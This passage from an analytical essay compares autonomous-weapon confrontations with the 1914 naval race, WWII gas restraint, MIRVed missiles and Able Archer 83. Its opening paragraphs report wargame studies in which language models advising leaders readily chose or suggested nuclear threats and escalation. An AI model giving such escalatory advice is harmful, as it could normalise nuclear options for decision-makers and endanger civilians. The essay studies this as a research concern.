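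The experts' choices are more relevant to autonomous weapons. The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training made no significant difference to those choices. After the misfire, the experts chose differently depending on whether China seemed to want to escalate. This suggests that human leaders may pay more attention to a rival's intentions than to the technology, even after a machine has killed people. But the game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether the weapon made anyone more willing to use nuclear weapons.

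None of these simulations tests how human leaders who own autonomous weapons would behave. Payne and Jensen's models made the leader's decision or advised on it, and nobody in those studies had to face the consequences. An autonomous weapon makes a much smaller decision, such as which aircraft to attack, and leaves the decision about nuclear use to people, who can be frightened. A model's readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons in a game is therefore weak evidence that a president would use them after losing a swarm of autonomous weapons.

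Human players also sometimes use nuclear weapons in games. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario of a cyber wargame by Schneider and colleagues, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. People may be bolder in a game than in office. A fair comparison would give people and models the same crisis and nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues list the lack of human answers among the limits of their study.

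A crisis between autonomous weapons could weaken restraint about nuclear use if leaders asked a language model for advice. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that planners who repeatedly see a model choose escalation will begin to find it normal. They cite no experiment that shows this, but Jensen and colleagues have a similar concern about how readily models suggest nuclear threats. A model that recommended such threats could make nuclear options more familiar to leaders, which drone fighting alone does not do.

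## Earlier arms races that seemed stable

No two nuclear powers have yet spent years facing each other with large autonomous forces, so nobody can check from experience whether leaders would be right to feel safe. But earlier rivals have both held dangerous weapons and believed they had the danger under control. Many European leaders believed this before 1914 and were disastrously wrong. In the Second World War, the main powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. The United States and the Soviet Union built huge nuclear arsenals and never fought a nuclear war, though historians disagree about how close they came in 1983.

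Three cases are too few to predict how an arms race in autonomous weapons would turn out. They can still show what leaders based their confidence on and help in judging whether autonomous weapons would give leaders the same reasons to be confident.

### The naval race before 1914

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to building a fleet that would have a real chance against Britain's in the North Sea. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. The fleet was also meant to press Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015).

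In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that older ones looked obsolete. Germany began building three such ships a year, then four. In 1909 many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, while Germans feared a surprise British attack. Britain ordered many more ships and raised taxes to pay for them.

Britain won the naval race with Germany. By 1914 Britain had 45 of the new battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required. In 1904 Germany had 24 battleships to Britain's 39, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. After a decade of enormous spending, Germany was therefore slightly further behind in relative terms, although the two counts cover different types of ship.

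The race did not lead directly to war. Michael Epkenhans, in Afflerbach and Stevenson's collection *An Improbable War* (2007), argues that its most acute phase was over by 1914, partly because the German navy had run out of money. Bönker agrees that diplomats had learned to set the issue aside, but argues that losing the race fed a panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, and that without this panic Germany would not have taken such risks in July 1914. According to the encyclopedia's broader article on the arms race, the naval rivalry played a more direct role by helping to bring Britain into what might have remained a European war.

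An arms race can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even when it has a clear winner, because the loser may think its position will only get worse. Negotiations might have helped, but neither side would accept a disadvantage. When the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, Tirpitz blocked any agreement that limited his programme, while Britain wanted a cheaper way to stay ahead.

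### Crises that ended peacefully

The wider balance in Europe looked fairly stable in 1904. France and its ally Russia together had 39 battleships, and Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had 34. Their armies were also roughly matched, and according to 1914-1918-online's survey of the arms race, neither alliance felt it had to catch up. But the balance depended on Russian strength. By 1905 Japan was defeating Russia in the Far East, where the Russians lost 15 battleships, and Germany took the opportunity to challenge France over Morocco.

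That was the first of several crises that could have started a general war.

| Crisis | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 1905–06 | Germany challenged French influence, hoping to separate Britain from France | Germany gained nothing, and British and French officers began planning together |
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia over Serbian and Russian objections | Russia backed down under German pressure |
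| Morocco, 1911 | Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir | Germany accepted land in central Africa and left Morocco to France |
| The Balkans, 1912–13 | Balkan states fought the Ottoman Empire and then each other | The great powers stayed out, helped by a conference of ambassadors in London |

Leaders had reasons to find this record reassuring. The great powers of Europe had gone four decades without fighting each other, their longest peace in at least four centuries, as the political scientist Jack Levy points out on the Cambridge Blog. Popular books by Ivan Bloch and Norman Angell argued that a major war would be too ruinous to make sense. In 1913 Kurt Riezler, personal assistant to the German chancellor, wrote that fear of the consequences made such a war practically impossible.

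Holger Afflerbach argues in *An Improbable War* that this confidence helped to cause the war. In his account, Europe's leaders did not expect a general war, and some were not cautious enough because they were sure nobody would risk one. Friedrich Kiessling adds that the leaders had compromised so often that they expected to do so again. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, is an example. He had hosted the London conference of 1912–13, and in July 1914 he proposed another, which Germany refused.

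Other historians see more fear than confidence in 1914, or see a deliberate choice of war. Stevenson (2020), in *The Cumulative Breakdown of Peace by 1914*, an extract from a 1997 article, argues that both alliances were by then willing to risk a general war and, if necessary, accept one. Austria-Hungary seemed to have run out of peaceful answers to South Slav nationalism within its borders, and Germany was increasingly drawn to violent answers to its insecurity. John Röhl goes further, arguing that German leaders started the war deliberately. Paul Schroeder puts more blame on the international system, whose increasingly brutal rules left Austria-Hungary feeling that it had no way out.

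Grey also offers evidence for this side. In early 1914 he said that excessive spending on arms "must lead to a catastrophe", which suggests he did not think peace was secure.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the fear and the confidence were about different things. Leaders could dread a general war and still believe that their next move would not cause one, or that they would win if it came. Helmuth von Moltke and Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the German and Austro-Hungarian chiefs of staff, both expected a war to devastate Europe, yet prepared to fight it. On 31 July 1914 a Bavarian general found officers at the War Ministry in Berlin beaming and shaking hands. Confidence in peace is probably the better explanation for the careless first steps of the July crisis, and fear of decline for why so few leaders stopped when war was close.

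The record of peaceful crises could also mislead leaders, because most of those crises ended when one side gave way, and a government that has given way once may be determined not to do it again. Suppose Germany would gain 10 if Russia backed down and lose 100 if it fought. Supporting Austria-Hungary against Russia is then worthwhile only if the chance of Russia backing down is above 91 per cent. A German leader who remembered Russia backing down in 1909 might have put the chance at 95 per cent, for an expected gain of 4.5. If the humiliation of 1909 had reduced the true chance to 70 per cent, the expected result would have been a loss of 23.

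None of this made war inevitable. In his chapter of *An Improbable War*, Stevenson argues that earlier arms races had ended without fighting and that this one might have settled into a cold war. Samuel Williamson argues that Austria-Hungary would not have chosen war without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. If they are right, European leaders were wrong to think that peace was secure, but they could have gone years without finding out.

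### Why the main powers did not use gas

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured about a million more. Most governments expected to face it in the next war. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all held stocks, and the British government issued gas masks to civilians. Germany also produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than the gases of 1918.

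Fear of retaliation is the best-known explanation for why these countries did not use gas against each other. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would drop it on German cities. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if its enemies did. German leaders may also have overestimated the Allies' chemical weapons. Otto Ambros, a chemist who oversaw production of nerve agents, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too, but the Allies had none.

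The strongest evidence for this explanation is that countries did use gas on opponents who could not retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used it in China from 1937, including hundreds of times in the fighting around Wuhan in 1938, but hardly ever against American or British troops. The Japanese army had the same weapons in both cases, and the clearest difference was that the Americans and British could respond with gas. Japan also fought them later in the war and often on small islands, so there were other differences too.

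Deterring gas attacks on an ally was harder. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would retaliate for gas attacks on China. Japan seems to have used less gas there afterwards, but it did not stop at once, and the United States never carried out the threat.

Gas was also not very useful to a modern army. It depended on the wind and weather, and troops with good masks could survive it. An attacking army had to wear masks too and cross ground it had contaminated. Germany won its early victories through speed, and gas would have slowed its army, which also relied on huge numbers of horses that were hard to protect.

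British planning in 1944 shows how these reasons combined. After German flying bombs began hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany. They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

As that remark suggests, moral objections had some influence, though they were probably not enough alone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it. Britain had, yet in 1940 it planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. The German government murdered vast numbers of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers, so horror at gas cannot explain why it refrained from using gas on the battlefield. The norm may have worked more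 slowly, by discouraging officers between the wars from preparing to use a weapon many of them disliked.

The war in the Pacific is the hardest case for the retaliation theory to explain. By 1945 Japan had almost no way to attack American cities with gas, and some senior American officers wanted to use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers. The United States still did not use it. Moral objections and a lack of preparation may explain this better than fear of retaliation, but Japan surrendered before the planned American invasion, when the temptation to use gas would have been greatest.

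Leaders in this case were mostly right to think they could avoid a gas war. Unlike leaders in 1914, they backed their confidence with masks, stockpiles and explicit threats. They expected restraint because they thought using gas would bring a terrible response, and they kept preparing in case they were wrong.

### Missiles with several warheads

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces. Both had bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles, and each could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. They had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of missile launchers. Leaders had good reason to think that neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose.

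The freeze did not cover warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with three warheads, each of which could hit a separate target. The Soviet Union followed a few years later, and its largest missiles could carry ten. Both countries could therefore keep to the limit on launchers while adding thousands of warheads.

An invented example shows why this increased the fear of a first strike. Two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos. A single warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo, so an attacker aims two at each. This raises the chance to 91 per cent if each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the other.

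| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Enemy missiles destroyed | Missiles the attacker has left | Missiles the enemy has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 455 | 0 | 545 |
| 10 | 200 | 910 | 800 | 90 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and ends up weaker than its victim. If each carries ten, the attacker destroys most of the enemy's missiles and keeps most of its own. The enemy can make the same calculation, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first, even if neither has become more aggressive.

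But the 90 surviving missiles in the second row would still carry 900 warheads, enough to destroy the attacker's cities many times over. Real arsenals also had missile submarines, which the other side could not reliably find. In the late 1970s some American politicians and strategists warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviet Union could destroy America's land-based missiles. The silos were in real danger, but a Soviet leader could not have escaped retaliation by destroying them.

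The new missiles therefore made crises less stable, mainly by adding to the pressure to launch on warning, though they did not make a first strike sensible. Altmann and Sauer write that scares over accidental nuclear war influenced the superpowers' decisions to limit missile defences and, later, to give priority to cutting missiles with several warheads. The superpowers could do this because they had noticed the danger and could count most of the weapons.

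### How dangerous was Able Archer?

US-Soviet relations were very poor by the autumn of 1983. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The United States invaded Grenada in October and was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the scenario, Soviet forces had attacked Western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes, first limited and then all-out.

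Many accounts claim that Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack and considered striking first. The main source is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who also worked for British intelligence. He recalled telegrams suggesting that Moscow feared NATO had begun a countdown to war. He linked this to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

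Leonard Perroots, then an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw Soviet and allied forces go on higher alert and advised against raising the American alert in response. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests he may have prevented an accidental war. In 1990, a board that advised the president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board was more cautious about Able Archer itself, saying that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously worried but that it was hard to tell how much.

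Drawing on archives across the former Soviet bloc, Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that there was no near miss. RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers wanted computers to combine signs of war such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, but did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the basic decisions about the project still had to be made.

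Soviet-bloc officers also knew a great deal about Able Archer. NATO held a similar exercise every year, and East German planners knew much of the 1983 script beforehand. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. According to a Soviet general, officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and believed they would recognise a real order to launch. A Czechoslovak intelligence report written afterwards covered the exercise in little more than a page.

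The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike. At its first meeting after the Able Archer exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Several senior Soviet officials later said that the exercise had not alarmed them, and some had not heard of it at the time.

Miles has the better evidence on the main question, since the opposing case relies heavily on one defector's memory and on what Western officials thought Soviet leaders believed. Some uncertainty remains because the KGB's archives are closed, and retired officials have reasons to present themselves as calm. The higher alert is evidence of concern, but it takes much less fear to put aircraft on alert than to start a nuclear war. Perroots could therefore have been right about what he saw but still have misjudged how close war was. The Soviet files also cannot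 show what would have happened if he had recommended matching the alert.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, welcomes Miles's account but asks what a crisis that did not happen can show about stability. Able Archer was a fairly easy test of stability because it was a familiar annual exercise that Soviet officers were watching closely. Torigian thinks the Soviet false alarm that September may be more revealing, because the warning system appeared to show real missiles. Able Archer is therefore weak evidence about whether the nuclear balance was fragile or robust.

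### Comparing the three cases with autonomous weapons

The three cases differ from a confrontation between autonomous weapons in why leaders expected restraint and in what would happen if that restraint failed.

| | General war in 1914 | Poison gas | Nuclear missiles | Clashes between autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why leaders expected restraint | War would ruin everyone | The enemy would reply with gas | The enemy would reply with nuclear weapons | Neither side would lose people |
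| Harm from a reply in kind | Very high | High | Catastrophic | Low if it hits only machines |
| Advantage of moving first | Large, in the view of many generals | Small | Large against silos, small against submarines | Possibly large for swarms |
| Whether a rival could recognise first use | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often not, because software is invisible |
| What happened | War | No battlefield use between the main powers | No nuclear war | Unknown |

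The most important difference between gas and drones is how much damage a reply in kind would do. In an invented example, a government could gain 5 units by using gas, but gas attacks on its own cities would do 50 units of damage. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of such a reply is above 10 per cent. If it could instead gain 5 units by sending drones to harass a rival's patrols, and the rival could respond by destroying drones worth 3 units, it should go ahead even if it is certain of that response.

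When both sides had gas, each was discouraged from using it, but having autonomous weapons on both sides would not discourage clashes between machines in the same way. To deter those clashes, a country would have to threaten something more valuable than the machines, such as an air base, or rely on the fear of a wider war. The comparison with gas works better for autonomous weapons that kill large numbers of people. If two countries could both release swarms that hunted people in cities, each might hold back for much the same reason that Britain and Germany did not drop gas on each other.

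The other reasons armies held back from using gas apply even less to autonomous weapons. Many officers disliked gas and thought it got in the way of their own troops. Drones, by contrast, have become central to the war in Ukraine, and militaries are asking for more autonomy because they expect it to help them win. It was also fairly easy to tell whether an army had used gas, so both sides could follow a rule of "no gas" without negotiating over details. A rule against autonomous attacks would be much harder to keep, because each side could rarely check whether the other was complying.

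Japan's conduct in China suggests that states may be quickest to use their most destructive autonomous weapons against opponents who have none. A government that did this might then have some confidence in the weapons when it confronted an equal, though its earlier experience would be a poor guide there.

Missiles with several warheads are a closer comparison than gas when considering who moves first. One such missile could threaten many other weapons. A drone swarm could too, much as Ukraine's truck-launched drones threatened Russian bombers in 2025. If two rivals had each hidden drones near the other's air bases, both would have a reason to strike before losing their aircraft, like the countries with ten-warhead missiles in the example.

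Two differences suggest that swarms would be less dangerous than those missiles. Losing an air force is not as bad as losing the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so governments would be under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning. Cheap drones are also easier to spread out and hide than missiles in silos, so both sides could keep a reserve. Neither difference would reduce the danger much if the swarms threatened nuclear forces.

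The superpowers could reduce the danger from their missiles partly because satellites could count silos and submarines, but counting drones would reveal little about their software. Altmann and Sauer add that arms races become especially unstable when a new technology promises a clear military advantage and each side has to guess how far the other has progressed. Governments may then deploy the technology before they can agree on limits. The failed talks of 1912 suggest that even easily counted weapons are hard to limit when one side wants to catch up and the other wants to stay ahead.

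The calm Soviet reaction to Able Archer may be the precedent that applies least to autonomous weapons. Soviet-bloc officers had seen the exercise before, had a spy inside NATO and could listen to its command network every hour. A government facing autonomous weapons might have watched them on patrol many times, but a software update could change their behaviour overnight without visible sign. Announcing exercises and keeping them similar from year to year would help. So would leaving out the most threatening elements, as the United States did in 1983 when it kept President Reagan and other senior leaders out of Able Archer.

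Europe before 1914 is the best example of how a belief in low risk could go wrong. Its leaders had been through several crises that ended without a general war, and many assumed that a rival would again stop short of one. Leaders with autonomous weapons could build up a similar record much faster, because clashes without casualties might happen every month. They might also believe both that a small clash was safe because it killed nobody and that a large war was impossible because it could turn nuclear, as in the stability–instability paradox.

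A government that had given way before might refuse to do so again, as Russia did in 1914. Its rival might not know that the government was debating internally whether tolerating earlier drone losses had been a mistake.

Leaders of nuclear powers today would have a much stronger reason than leaders in 1914 to stop once they saw that a clash was spreading. Many leaders in 1914 thought they could win a general war, and some thought they had better fight it before their enemies grew stronger. Nuclear powers with second-strike capabilities cannot reasonably expect either side to win such a war. The comparison with 1914 is therefore most worrying for the earlier stage, when leaders might not yet see that the clash is spreading.

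Fear can also improve policy even when it is mistaken. Torigian notes that Reagan came to believe Soviet leaders had really feared an attack in 1983, which was one reason he sought a more stable relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, that scare never happened, but Reagan still learned a useful lesson from it. A month of drone losses that killed nobody would probably not frighten a president into seeking stability, even if it had come closer to causing a war than Able Archer did.
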